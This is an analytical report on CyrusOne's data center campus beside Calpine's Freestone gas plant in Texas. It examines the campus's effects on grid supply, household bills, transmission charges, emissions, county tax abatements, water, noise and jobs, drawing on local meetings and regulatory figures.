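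The shares later lost far more than they had gained in February. In the spring, Constellation bought back about 1.2 million shares at an average of roughly $285, and Dominguez called the price compelling. On 25 November the shares closed at $235.28, the lowest in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Constellation Energy Falls to $235.28, Undercutting Its Prior Annual Low* (2026). Constellation had valued its shares slightly higher, at $238, when it agreed to buy Calpine.

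## Effects on power supply, bills and emissions

The main objection to the Freestone deal is that it adds demand without adding supply. Constellation announced no new power plant with the agreement, and the plant next to the data center already sells all its output. Constellation replies that Texas has plenty of power in all but a few hours of the year. The evidence mostly supports this for a single campus that shuts off when power is scarce, but using the spare power means burning more gas. The deal will probably have little effect on household bills, though CyrusOne's promise of no effect is too strong.

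### New supply at Freestone

The only recent addition at the site is Pin Oak, the 460 MW peaking plant that opened in May 2026. It is larger than Phase 1, but according to the Office of the Texas Governor, Calpine and the governor announced it in December 2023. That was more than two years before the CyrusOne agreement. Calpine may have built the plant because it expected data center demand in general to grow, but there is no sign that it did so because of this contract.

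Pin Oak's state loan also limits how much of the plant's capacity the data center could claim. The Texas Legislature's *Utilities Code* restricts service to private use networks, and the PUCT's loan rule, reproduced in Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, caps those networks' share at just under half of the new capacity, or 230 MW at Pin Oak. The loan covers 60% of the plant's $464 million cost, according to KSST Radio's *Abbott Announces $278 Million Loan for Freestone County Power Plant* (2025).

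Calpine's proposed battery could help on summer evenings, but it would only store electricity made by other plants, so the campus's electricity will have to come from plants that already exist. If Freestone ran at its nameplate capacity all year, it would produce about 9.08 million MWh, 2.6 million more than in 2025. If maintenance and breakdowns reduced that total by 10%, the spare output would be about 1.7 million MWh, roughly half of the 3.33 million MWh that Phase 1 would use at full draw.

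Calpine's other Texas plants have more unused capacity. Its fleet of about 9,000 MW ran at roughly 61% of capacity in 2025, excluding peaking plants. Raising that to 90% would add about 23 million MWh a year, almost seven times Phase 1's maximum use.

### Peak hours and the rest of the year

In August 2026, Dominguez argued for relying on existing plants. "We have a peak capacity concern, not an energy concern," he said, according to Utility Dive. He argued that the power system has significant spare capacity in more than 99% of hours, and that batteries, peaking plants and demand response, in which customers use less power when supply is tight, can cover the rest. He said the country would never build its data economy if data centers had to wait for new power plants.

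A data center that shut off for 88 hours a year would lose only about 1% of its annual electricity. A new plant built to supply it during those hours would stand idle or compete with existing plants for most of the year.

The cost of Pin Oak supports this argument. The 460 MW plant cost $464 million, or about $1,010 per kW, a third of Dominguez's estimate for a new combined-cycle plant. A peaking plant burns more gas per MWh, but that matters little if it runs only a few hundred hours a year. When existing plants can supply the rest of the demand, a peaking plant is a much cheaper way to cover the peaks.

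The data center at Freestone is meant to cut its power use when the grid is short of supply. If it stops drawing power entirely, as required, Texas needs no new plant to serve it during those hours.

But as more data centers use the spare capacity, demand comes close to the available supply more often. Dominguez's 99% describes today's system and could be too high for a grid with tens of thousands of megawatts of new round-the-clock demand. Batteries that cover a two-hour evening peak are also of limited use in a winter storm that lasts for days.

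### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The federal government has promoted a different approach. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which President Trump announced on 4 March, calls on technology companies to "build, bring, or buy" generation for their data centers from "new or otherwise additive power plants" and to cover its full cost. Companies also promise to pay for grid upgrades, to pay for the power and infrastructure brought online for them even if they don't use it, and to make backup generators available during shortages where possible.

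The pledge is not legally binding, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Seven AI companies signed it in March, and 28 data center developers, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives and 23 governors joined them in July. The governors, including Abbott, promised to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions.

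The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page lists CyrusOne and Oncor as signatories, but not Constellation or Calpine. The list gives no dates, but CyrusOne probably joined with the other developers in July, five months after the Freestone announcement. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are also listed, so if the tenant is one of the largest hyperscalers, it has probably signed too.

The Freestone deal, as the companies have described it, doesn't meet the pledge's first commitment. The plant is 24 years old, and CyrusOne hasn't announced a purchase from a new one. The companies could argue that "otherwise additive" covers extra output from existing plants, since the pledge doesn't define the phrase. That reading would allow almost any gas plant with unused capacity to qualify, which would largely undo the commitment to bring new supply. CyrusOne or its tenant could still buy power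 from a new plant elsewhere in Texas.

The Freestone agreement does better on the pledge's other commitments. CyrusOne has promised to pay for transmission upgrades. The state can enforce the PUCT's curtailment condition, which makes it stronger than the pledge's provision on sharing backup generation "whenever possible".

The pledge is not legally binding, but Dominguez told investors on a call in March that it had led Constellation to "rethink and renegotiate" some of the power contracts it was working on (Constellation, 2026). The changes were meant to prepare for new rules in PJM. He said customers could meet such rules by adding capacity such as batteries or gas plants, paying the grid operator for backup capacity, or cutting their own demand at peak times, which is the approach used at Freestone.

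Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* discusses the risk that data center demand never arrives or disappears after a few years. It cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might not materialize. Other customers could then have to pay for equipment built to serve that demand. This risk is lower at Freestone than at a remote site because the plant and its main transmission lines already exist, and Calpine could go back to selling the power to others.

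Other Texas projects come closer to what the pledge describes:

- In August, the power company NRG unveiled a 1.2 GW combined-cycle plant backed by a 15-year contract, according to Patel (2026), in *The POWER Interview*.
- Google and the energy developer Intersect are pairing a data center in the Panhandle with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas, as Patel (2026), in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*, reports.
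- Crusoe is powering a 900 MW campus in Abilene entirely with its own gas generation and batteries, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026).

These projects show that developers can bring new supply in Texas, but not every developer could necessarily do so as quickly, because turbines for new gas plants are in limited supply. New supply also isn't necessarily cleaner, since a data center with its own gas plant may emit as much as one that draws on Freestone.

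### ERCOT's forecasts

How much Texas can rely on existing plants depends on how fast demand grows, and ERCOT's recent figures for 2032 differ by a factor of two. In April, ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW, which it had to prepare under new state requirements. *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that ERCOT officials thought the long-term forecast was probably too high. In July, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, gave a Texas Senate committee a figure of about 175,000 MW (Cobler, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, 2026).

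Even the lower figure is almost double Texas's record of 91,308 MW, set on 22 July 2026. Phase 1 at Freestone would account for less than 0.5% of that growth. If the forecast is right, Texas will need many new plants whether or not CyrusOne builds this campus.

Cobler reports that when demand reached its July record at around 5 p.m., ERCOT had more than 20,000 MW to spare and didn't need to ask Texans to save power. Solar farms supplied more than 45% of the electricity at times that summer, and batteries delivered a record 11,980 MW on the day of the peak. State regulators nevertheless want more gas plants for the hours after sunset.

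ERCOT therefore plans for two peaks. Its monthly report for December 2025 distinguishes peak load, the highest demand in a season, from net peak load, which accounts for changes in wind and solar output (ERCOT, 2026). Supply can be tighter on a summer evening than in the afternoon, even though people use less electricity, because solar output falls faster than demand. The 20,000 MW available at 5 p.m. is thus a poor measure of the spare supply for a data center that also runs at 9 p.m.

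ERCOT also publishes a planning reserve margin, which *Grid Insights Future Resource Adequacy* (2025) describes as the capacity left over after meeting firm demand, the demand ERCOT must plan to serve. In the December 2025 report, the forecast margin was 18.3% for the peak hour of summer 2026 and turned negative in 2028, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026).

A negative margin would mean that Texas couldn't meet its expected peak demand even if every plant performed as planned. But the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argues that far fewer large loads will connect than have asked to, partly because of SB 6. The actual margin would then be higher.

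If planners count Phase 1 as firm demand, its 380 MW lowers the reserve margin by about 0.4 percentage points at the current peak, and both phases together lower it by about 0.8 points. If they leave Phase 1 out because it has to curtail completely, its effect is close to zero.

ERCOT was due to update these figures in May 2026. ERCOT (2026) explained in its monthly report for June that the PUCT let it skip the update because its adjusted forecast depended on the Batch Zero classifications. The governor's pause then delayed those classifications.

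Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that the consulting firm Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection to lack matching generation by 2030. The estimate mainly shows that most of the queue can't be built by then. Even so, a fifth of the 474 GW in ERCOT's queue in August is about 95 GW, more than the whole grid has ever used at once.

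### Wholesale prices and household bills

CyrusOne tells residents that homes and businesses "will not see their electric bills increase because of this data center". The data center could affect Texas electricity bills mainly through the cost of electricity, which follows wholesale prices over time, and the cost of the lines that deliver it.

New demand tends to raise wholesale prices because ERCOT has to use more expensive plants to meet it. Phase 1 at full draw would add about 0.7% to the roughly 500 million MWh that the ERCOT grid supplies each year. In most hours, another gas plant with similar costs could provide the extra power, so the effect on the price should be small. The effect would be larger when supply is tight, but the data center may have to reduce its power use in the worst of those hours.

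If the average wholesale price rose by $0.10 per MWh, for example, ERCOT customers would eventually pay about $50 million more a year. A home that uses 14 MWh a year would pay $1.40 more. Many households wouldn't see the increase until they renewed a fixed-price plan. Neither company has published an estimate of the price effect.

What Constellation told investors is hard to reconcile with CyrusOne's promise to residents. Dominguez expects low ERCOT prices to recover as data centers open, and told investors that the market would "start to tighten up". He was referring to data centers as a group. One campus may have a negligible effect on prices, as every developer can say of its own project, but together the projects could raise prices considerably.

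Any increase in bills would also affect customers far beyond Freestone County, because retailers buy power at prices averaged over large zones. People living beside the campus would pay about the same extra amount as customers in Dallas.

### Who pays for the transmission lines

Texas pools the cost of its high-voltage lines across the whole ERCOT grid. Each local utility pays a share based on the four summer peak intervals and passes it on to its customers. Homes usually pay through a charge on each kilowatt-hour.

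CyrusOne's promise to pay for upgrades protects other customers from the cost of new equipment for the campus, but it doesn't determine how much CyrusOne will pay toward the existing network. Connecting behind the meter could reduce Phase 1's charges for that network by at least $19 million a year.

This weakens CyrusOne's argument that demand from large users "actually tends to lower rates for other customers" because it spreads fixed costs over more users. CyrusOne attributes this finding to research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California. It doesn't name the study, but the description matches a 2025 study that compared electricity prices and demand in US states from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases.

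The study measured growth in each state's total demand, not the effect of individual data centers, and its period ended before most of the largest AI campuses opened. Growth can lower average prices when a state has spare capacity in its power plants and lines, and raise them when it has to build more. If demand doubles by 2032, Texas may have less spare capacity than it did in the years studied.

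New customers can reduce other customers' share of fixed costs only if they pay part of those costs. At Freestone, the netting rules could let CyrusOne avoid most of its share. Other customers would then pay for most of the network capacity needed to supply the campus when the plant is down.

Spread over all ERCOT customers, $19 million comes to about four cents per MWh, or around 50 cents a year for a home using 14 MWh. But if 10,000 MW of data centers avoided the charge in the same way, the missing contribution would be $500 million a year, or about $14 per home. Other customers wouldn't necessarily pay more than they do today, but they would miss out on lower bills that the data centers' payments could have brought.

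The PUCT could change this by charging for everything the data center consumes, without subtracting the plant's output. Potomac Economics, ERCOT's independent market monitor, has long recommended replacing the four-peak method because customers can avoid the charge without reducing the cost of the network.

Dominguez has also argued that data centers can lower bills. In March he cited a study by the consulting firm Brattle, which found that using the grid more fully in ordinary hours, and more flexibly at peaks, could save US consumers tens of billions of dollars a year. Freestone's curtailment terms fit well with the idea of flexibility at peaks, but whether fuller use in ordinary hours lowers bills again depends on what the data center pays toward the grid.

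### Carbon dioxide from the power supply

One way to estimate the data center's emissions is to assign it a share of Freestone's. The other is to estimate how much more carbon dioxide (CO2) Texas power plants would release because the data center exists.

Freestone's fuel use gives the assigned share. Burning one MMBtu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of CO2, and the plant uses about 7.9 MMBtu per MWh:

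7.9 MMBtu × 53 kg = about 419 kg, or 0.42 metric tons of CO2 per MWh.

At full draw, Phase 1 would account for about 1.4 million tons a year, roughly as much as 300,000 typical US cars emit. At 80% use, it would account for 1.1 million tons. Both phases at full draw would account for 2.8 million tons.

But those emissions aren't all new. Freestone emitted about 2.7 million tons in 2025 without the data center. If it generated the same amount of electricity in a future year and CyrusOne took half, Freestone's emissions wouldn't change. The increase would come from other plants that ran more to supply Freestone's former customers.

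The table shows how much the increase depends on which plants those are. It assumes 7 MMBtu per MWh for a typical combined-cycle plant, 10 for a gas peaking plant, and about one ton of CO2 per MWh for coal.

| Source of the extra electricity | Tons of CO2 per MWh | Phase 1 at full draw, tons a year | Phase 1 at 80%, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind or solar that would otherwise go unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
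| Typical combined-cycle plant | 0.37 | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Freestone itself | 0.42 | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Gas peaking plant | 0.53 | 1.8 million | 1.4 million |
| Coal plant | 1.0 | 3.3 million | 2.7 million |

The mix of plants supplying the extra electricity would change by the hour. On a windy spring night, the data center might use wind power that would otherwise be wasted, while on a summer evening a gas plant would probably supply it. If combined-cycle plants provided 70% of the extra electricity at Freestone's emission rate, coal plants 20% and unused wind or solar 10%, Phase 1 would add about 1.6 million tons of emissions a year at full draw. These percentages are illustrative, but combined-cycle plants probably have the largest share, since Dominguez expects data centers to make them run more.

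Over time, the campus could also affect which plants companies build and close. Steady demand and higher prices might encourage new solar farms and batteries, which would reduce the increase in emissions. They might also keep an old coal plant open, or help persuade Calpine to run Freestone into the 2040s.

These figures exclude leaks from wells and pipelines of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas. At full draw, Phase 1 would need about 26 million MMBtu of gas a year at Freestone's efficiency. Each 1% of that gas that leaked would add the equivalent of about 150,000 tons of CO2 a year, based on methane's warming effect over a century. That is roughly a tenth of the emissions from burning the gas.

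### Backup generators and air permits

Backup generators would add little CO2 but could have a larger effect on local air quality. If Phase 1 ran entirely on diesel generators for 50 hours in a year, they would produce 19,000 MWh and about 13,000 tons of CO2, around 1% of the emissions from its normal supply.

Diesel engines also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The federal standard for large emergency engines allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour, so running the generators for those 50 hours could produce about 120 tons of these pollutants. Large generators that meet the stricter standard for regular use may emit 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, or about 13 tons over the same period. CyrusOne promises "modern emissions controls" but doesn't tell residents which standard its generators will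 meet.

The choice of engines could affect how the campus responds to curtailment. Federal rules let emergency engines run without a time limit in an emergency, but generally allow only 100 hours a year for testing and other purposes. ERCOT can order the Freestone data center to curtail before declaring an emergency, and it is less clear how engine hours during that period would count. Cleaner engines with a permit for regular use would avoid the problem but cost more.

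The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues the state's air permits. Small groups of emergency generators can often operate under standard conditions without an individual review. A campus with more than 100 large engines may exceed the emission limits for those standard conditions and need its own permit, which would limit operating hours and pollution. Residents can't judge how much pollution to expect during a long power shortage until the number, size and type of generators are public.

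### CyrusOne's 2030 climate target

CyrusOne, then a listed company, pledged in 2020 to make its data centers carbon neutral by 2040, mainly through renewable energy and more efficient buildings (CyrusOne, 2020). It later changed the target date to 2030. The company said it would buy renewable electricity faster and look for alternatives to diesel backup generators.

The Freestone campus makes CyrusOne's 2030 climate target harder to reach. If Phase 1 opens in late 2027, the company will have little more than two years before 2030 to deal with new demand that could account for more than a million tons of CO2 a year. On its page for Freestone residents, CyrusOne mentions "climate-neutral initiatives" but doesn't give the 2030 date or explain how it will count the campus's power.

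CyrusOne can still meet the target in its reported emissions. Companies commonly buy certificates from wind and solar farms and subtract the matching electricity when they report emissions, even if their buildings draw power from a gas plant. To cover Phase 1 at full draw, CyrusOne would need certificates for the annual output of about 1,100 MW of wind farms or 1,500 MW of solar farms, assuming they produce 35% and 25% of their maximum output over a year, respectively. CyrusOne might also leave the electricity out of its own total if the tenant buys the power and counts the emissions.

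The benefit of such purchases depends on what CyrusOne or its tenant buys. Certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway lower the company's reported emissions but not the amount of gas Texas burns. Buying nuclear power from the South Texas Project would have the same effect, because the plant already runs most of the time. A long-term contract that let a developer build a new wind or solar farm would do more, because it would add clean electricity to the grid. It could also bring the deal closer to meeting the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but the campus would still need gas or stored power on windless nights.

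## The campus and Freestone County

CyrusOne broke ground in Freestone County on 4 June 2026, while residents were fighting its request for a second county tax abatement. Less than two weeks later, it dropped the request but kept the project. If CyrusOne builds Phase 2 without the abatement, the county will collect more tax but have less say over how Phase 2 affects the neighbors.

### The site and construction

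The campus is on FM 488, beside the power plant and near the Richland Chambers dam. The Freestone County Times reports that CyrusOne's local company, C1 Freestone LLC, planned Phase 1 for 507 acres. The plant's site covers about 506 acres, so Phase 1 may be going up on land that Calpine already owned, though the similar acreage could be a coincidence. If so, CyrusOne's statement that it buys only from willing landowners would apply mainly to Phase 2, for which it was buying 218.1 acres across the road from several county residents. Together the two phases cover 725 acres, a little more than a square mile.

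CyrusOne named Rogers-O'Brien Construction as a partner at the groundbreaking, which suggests that the firm is the main contractor. In its notice in the Freestone County Times, CyrusOne also thanked the mayor of Fairfield, Bobby Nichols, and the county judge, Lloyd Lane, who leads the commissioners court, the elected body that runs the county.

CyrusOne has said little about its progress since June. On its page for residents, the company gives no construction schedule and still promises a career fair "once the project is approved", although work has begun. Any building CyrusOne finishes will need ERCOT's permission to draw power.

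### How a Texas tax abatement works

Texas counties depend heavily on property tax. Chapter 312 of the state's Tax Code allows a county to forgo some of that tax on a new project for up to ten years. The abatement applies only to the value that the project adds, so the owner still pays tax on what the property was worth before. The process has five main steps:

1. The county adopts guidelines for abatements after a public hearing, as Fort Bend County (2025) did. Bastrop County's guidelines require new businesses to invest at least $20 million and create at least 25 jobs, according to the Elgin Courier.
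2. The developer applies, and the two sides negotiate. CyrusOne applied in Jack County, northwest of Fort Worth, on 12 January 2026. The commissioners hired a tax consultant the same day to negotiate for them, according to the Jacksboro Herald-Gazette's *County to consider tax abatement for data center*.
3. The county notifies the public and the other local bodies that tax the property. Jack County had to postpone its hearing because it had put the notice on its website but not in the local newspaper, as the Jacksboro Herald-Gazette's *Hearing rescheduled* explains.
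4. The commissioners hold a hearing and vote on whether to create a reinvestment zone, an area where they may grant abatements. Creating the zone doesn't reduce anyone's taxes.
5. The commissioners vote on the agreement itself, which sets out how much tax the county forgoes, for how long, and what the developer must do in return. State law requires a way for the county to recover the lost tax if the developer doesn't make the promised improvements.

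School districts can't grant tax abatements under Chapter 312, so a data center pays its full school taxes. Other local bodies, such as hospital districts, decide for themselves whether to grant them.

Freestone County had already created reinvestment zones for energy projects. It created its tenth zone in June 2025 for an $88 million solar farm, according to the Freestone County Times (2025).

### The Phase 1 terms

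The commissioners held a hearing on the CyrusOne project on 3 December 2025 and voted unanimously to create Reinvestment Zone Number 12. The newspaper's report gives the year as 2026, but that must be a mistake, because the report places the hearing on a Wednesday, which matches the 2025 date, and CyrusOne had started construction by June 2026.

CyrusOne would invest at least $600 million in the initial stage and pay the county $850,000 a year for ten years in place of taxes, or $8.5 million in all. The Freestone County Times reported that the real estate investment could be well over $2 billion, and that the tenant's servers and chips could double the total investment.

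These figures make CyrusOne's claim of "over $500 million" across multiple phases look very low. If the $2 billion refers to Phase 1, it is about $5.3 million per MW, fairly close to the $6.3 million per MW implied by Calpine's announcement for the first phase at Thad Hill. The $500 million is probably a cautious minimum rather than an estimate of the campus's cost.

The newspaper didn't report what share of the tax the county would forgo. The $850,000 could replace the county's tax entirely, or it could be a minimum, which is how CyrusOne describes a similar payment in its proposal to Jack County. If it replaces the tax, the county loses money whenever its tax rate is higher than

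$850,000 ÷ $600 million = 0.142%,

or about 14 cents per $100 of property value. Texas counties commonly charge at least twice that.

The coverage also doesn't list any noise or lighting limits attached to the Phase 1 abatement. The abatement agreement is a public record, so residents can ask the county for a copy.

CyrusOne may have given the county money separately. *CyrusOne pledges $1.2 million to Freestone County for public safety* (2025), Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary of a commissioners' meeting, describes a donation mainly for emergency radios and fire trucks. If the summary is right, the donation was larger than one year's payment of $850,000.

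### What an abatement costs a county

CyrusOne's agreement in Medina County, west of San Antonio, shows how much tax a county can forgo. Commissioners designated a 244-acre site near Castroville as a reinvestment zone in September 2025, according to Devine News' *Cyrus One… County schedules action on 80% tax abatement*. They later agreed to forgo 80% of the county's maintenance and operations tax on the $600 million project for ten years, Riecher reports in *County approves 80 % tax break for new data center project*. The abatement doesn't cover the taxes that pay for the county's debts and farm-to-market roads.

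If the operations tax were 40 cents per $100 of value, a round number chosen for the example, and the project's value stayed at $600 million, the full tax would be $2.4 million a year. CyrusOne would pay $480,000 of it and the county would forgo $1.92 million, or $19.2 million over ten years.

The table applies the same rate and value to CyrusOne's other Texas proposals. The Freestone row assumes that the fixed payment replaces the county's tax.

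| Agreement or proposal | Share of tax forgone | Paid to the county each year | Forgone each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina County | 80% | $480,000 | $1.92 million |
| Freestone County, Phase 1 | about 65% | $850,000 | $1.55 million |
| Jack County, first proposal | 30% | $1.68 million | $720,000 |
| Jack County, revised proposal | 15% | $2.04 million | $360,000 |

The share of tax Freestone County would forgo depends heavily on the property's value. If the county assessed Phase 1 at $2 billion, the full tax at this rate would be $8 million, and the county would forgo 89% of it by accepting a fixed payment of $850,000.

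Medina's county judge, Keith Lutz, forecast that the project would bring in $78.9 million over ten years for all local taxing bodies combined. The school district would probably receive most of it. On $600 million of property, that total implies a combined tax rate of about $1.32 per $100 after the abatement. This is plausible for Texas, but only if the property keeps its value or CyrusOne invests more than the minimum, since electrical and cooling equipment usually loses taxable value as it ages.

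### The June 2026 meetings

The county published notice of the proposed Phase 2 zone on 13 May and set the hearing for 17 June. Two weeks before the hearing, so many residents came to a regular commissioners' meeting that it had to move to a larger room. More than a dozen spoke about the data center, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Citizens Voice Concerns to FreeCo Commissioners*. They worried about water, noise, health, electricity bills and the loss of land. Toni Abram of Fairfield asked for a one- to two-year pause so the commissioners could study the project. The data center wasn't on the agenda, so the commissioners couldn't respond.

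CyrusOne broke ground the next day.

Lane called a special meeting for 10 June. Three CyrusOne representatives spoke first and said, among other things, that "there is a lot of bad information out there" about data centers. About 30 residents spoke next. Some accused the company of contradicting itself, and others said they didn't need the money if it harmed their way of life. The Freestone County Times (2026) reports that the sheriff once had to step in to let the commissioners speak.

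The commissioners argued for the project by citing the revenue it would bring and what they had seen at another site. Will McSwane said the project would help the county build a jail and a school and improve infrastructure without raising taxes. Lane makes a similar argument in a statement on CyrusOne's page for residents, saying that the county has a deficit and that its tax base shrinks every year.

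Payments of $850,000 a year might cover the running costs of a jail but not its construction, so McSwane's list is ambitious. The school district, not the county, would build a school. The district can collect its full tax on the data center, although the state's school finance system offsets much of what a district gains for operating costs. But districts keep the taxes they raise to repay construction bonds, so a larger tax base would make a new school cheaper for other taxpayers.

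The commissioners had also toured a data center in Allen, a Dallas suburb, that was supposed to be nearly identical to the one planned for Freestone. Clyde Ridge said people living next to it had told them it was "just another building". McSwane said they had measured the sound there and found it well under the limit.

By 17 June, the date set for the hearing, the county's lawyers had learned that CyrusOne no longer wanted an abatement for Phase 2. The county cancelled the hearing, but the commissioners listened to another 15 to 20 residents, most of whom opposed the project. Lane told a full courtroom, "We can't hold them to anything," according to the Freestone County Times (2026). He said that the abatement had been the county's only way to influence the project, and urged residents to contact the governor and their legislators. He added that three more data centers might come to the county.

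CyrusOne didn't publicly explain why it withdrew. The opposition may have made the tax break not worth pursuing, especially if the company expected to have to accept stricter conditions. Some large technology companies had also turned against local tax breaks. Medina County ended a 2021 abatement for Microsoft after the company said it would stop seeking abatements for new data centers and try to end existing ones (Riecher, *Medina County terminates 2021 tax deal with Microsoft*).

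### Water

CyrusOne told the June meeting that its closed-loop cooling system would use about 1,000 gallons of water per building per day. It explains the water use more clearly in its material for Jack County, where it estimates 1,100 gallons per building for restrooms, sinks, breakrooms and cleaning, and none for routine cooling.

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which removes heat effectively but requires constant replacement of the water. Evaporation uses about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat removed. If Phase 1 had 300 MW of servers and cooled them only by evaporation, it would need nearly 3 million gallons a day.

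In a closed loop, the same water circulates between the servers and chillers, which transfer the water's heat to the outside air much as a home air conditioner does. CyrusOne plans to truck in the water for the first fill and use an existing well for toilets and drinking fountains.

CyrusOne hasn't said how many buildings it will put up at Freestone. Its *Jack County, TX* describes a first phase in that county of two buildings with at least 144 MW of computing equipment, or about 72 MW each. If the Freestone buildings are similar, Phase 1 would have four or five of them and use around 5,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 15 homes. CyrusOne tells residents that one of its data centers uses less water than a grocery store, which it puts at 2,000 to 5,000 gallons. Each building would, but Phase 1 as a whole would use about as much as a large store.

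If CyrusOne builds the cooling system it describes, there is little evidence to support residents' fears that it would drain the local aquifer. One speaker said that water used by data centers is gone forever. That describes evaporative cooling better than CyrusOne's system, but even evaporated water returns as rain, though seldom to the same aquifer.

The closed loop saves water but uses more electricity. A chiller has to heat its refrigerant above the temperature of the outside air before the heat will flow out. The air may reach 100°F on a Texas afternoon, when evaporation can still cool water to below 80°F. In such heat, an air-cooled chiller might remove 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with 5 for a system that uses evaporation. Cooling 100 MW of servers would then take 33 MW instead of 20 MW. Within a limit of 380 MW, CyrusOne's tenant could run about 285 MW of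 servers instead of 317 MW.

These efficiencies are illustrative. The difference shrinks in cool weather, when outside air can do much of the cooling without the compressors, or if the tenant's chips can tolerate warmer cooling water. But the extra demand is greatest on hot afternoons, when Texans are also running their air conditioners.

CyrusOne's comparison with a grocery store leaves out the water used by the power plants that supply the campus. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons per MWh. If plants like that supplied all of Phase 1 at full draw, they would evaporate about 1.8 million gallons a day, hundreds of times what the campus would use on site. That water wouldn't necessarily come from Freestone County, because the extra electricity could come from plants anywhere on the grid.

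### Noise

CyrusOne's representatives said the data center would typically produce 45 to 55 decibels, no louder than people speaking at normal volume. The comparison is fair, since conversation is usually about 60 decibels, but a data center's fans run continuously. People also notice a steady sound more at night in the country, where background noise can fall below 35 decibels.

In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended keeping average outdoor noise around homes to 55 decibels or less. The agency's average adds 10 decibels to nighttime sound because people are trying to sleep, so a constant sound of 49 decibels reaches that level. The lower end of CyrusOne's range would meet the recommendation at a nearby home, but the upper end would exceed it by about 6 decibels.

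The sound reading depends on where CyrusOne measures it, because the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance from a compact source doubles. A level of 55 decibels at the edge of the site could therefore be much lower at a house half a mile away. Before the meetings, the Freestone County Times article *CyrusOne Data Center* (2026), credited to the chatbot Grok, suggested that residents ask for predicted sound levels at the nearest homes. CyrusOne's page for residents gives no such predictions, although it says that acoustic consultants study each site before construction.

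The page also includes a promise that sound will "meet applicable state and local requirements". This promise means little outside a Texas city, because most counties can't set general noise limits and the state's disorderly conduct law presumes a noise to be unreasonable only above 85 decibels. In its Jack County proposal, CyrusOne accepts enforceable limits at nearby homes of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. That daytime limit is 10 decibels above the highest level CyrusOne described to Freestone residents, an increase most people would hear as roughly a doubling in loudness.

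The commissioners' visit to Allen is useful evidence, but only for a suburb, where traffic can mask the sound of fans. They didn't give their readings at the meeting or say how busy the data center was. The Freestone site also has background noise, from a large power plant and the Pin Oak turbines next to it. A fair test would measure the sound at the nearest homes before the campus opens and again on a hot night when it is under heavy load.

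Noise is the residents' best-supported objection about life near the campus. Several residents were most worried about infrasound, which is sound too low to hear, but experiments that exposed volunteers to infrasound like that from wind turbines have found no harm to sleep or health. The low hum that people can hear is a more reasonable concern. It passes through walls easily, and ordinary decibel readings understate it because they give less weight to low frequencies.

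### Jobs

CyrusOne said at the June meeting that each finished building would have 40 jobs. On its page for residents, it promises "hundreds of permanent, full-time employees" on the campus. At 40 jobs per building, the four or five buildings in Phase 1 would employ 160 to 200 people, and both phases together might employ more than 300. Both claims can be true, but "hundreds" probably depends on Phase 2, which CyrusOne hasn't committed to build.

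Projected jobs are also less certain than promised ones. *The most well-staffed data center in Illinois?* (Raju, 2026) reports that CyrusOne projected 100 jobs for a project in that state, while a state document set a minimum of 25. If the same ratio held at Freestone, the projected 40 jobs per building would become 10.

Even 160 steady jobs would matter in a county of about 20,000 people, though some would go to workers who commute or move in. CyrusOne says many of the jobs won't require a college degree, and it has pledged at least $10,000 a year in scholarships at Texas State Technical College for students who want to work in data centers. It also expects hundreds of temporary construction jobs.

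### Other objections

One resident said that emissions from data centers cause "blue baby syndrome", a condition in which an infant's blood carries too little oxygen. The usual cause is nitrate in drinking water, often from fertilizer or septic systems. The claim may come from reports about farm country in Oregon, where data centers evaporate groundwater that already contains nitrate, leaving wastewater with a higher concentration of it. A sealed cooling loop with no routine discharge wouldn't produce this wastewater.

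On 3 June, another resident said that 44 of the 50 states were trying to stop AI data centers. No state had a moratorium on them at the time. New York introduced the country's first statewide pause on permits on 14 July, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*. The resident may have been counting states where legislators had proposed restrictions.

Complaints about secrecy have more substance. The county published notices, and the newspaper pointed out that it had printed one before the first hearing. But that hearing was two months before Constellation announced the project, and the applicant's name, C1 Freestone LLC, would have meant nothing to most readers. Many residents seem to have learned about the project only after the county had approved the Phase 1 zone. CyrusOne still won't name its tenant.

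Some objections don't depend on technical evidence. Residents who value a quiet, rural landscape would lose some of it even if CyrusOne met every promise about water, light and sound. One speaker said the land could never go back to other uses. That is too strong, but clearing a site covered with concrete and electrical equipment would be expensive, and nobody has publicly promised to pay for it.

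Residents' worries about air pollution and higher electricity bills also have some basis, although one campus is unlikely to raise bills much.

### What the county can still control

Lane was mostly right that the county had lost its influence over Phase 2. Texas counties generally can't zone land, but they can offer a tax abatement in return for conditions they have no power to impose. Lane had told residents a week earlier that CyrusOne "could do this project without us". If so, the county was giving up tax revenue to get enforceable conditions and a guaranteed minimum payment, rather than to attract the investment.

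The withdrawal therefore has a benefit that Lane didn't mention at the meeting. If Phase 2 added $600 million of taxable property at the 40-cent rate used above, the county would collect $2.4 million a year. On the Phase 1 terms it might have collected only $850,000. The county could spend the difference on roads or emergency services, for example, but the extra money wouldn't let it require CyrusOne to run quieter fans.

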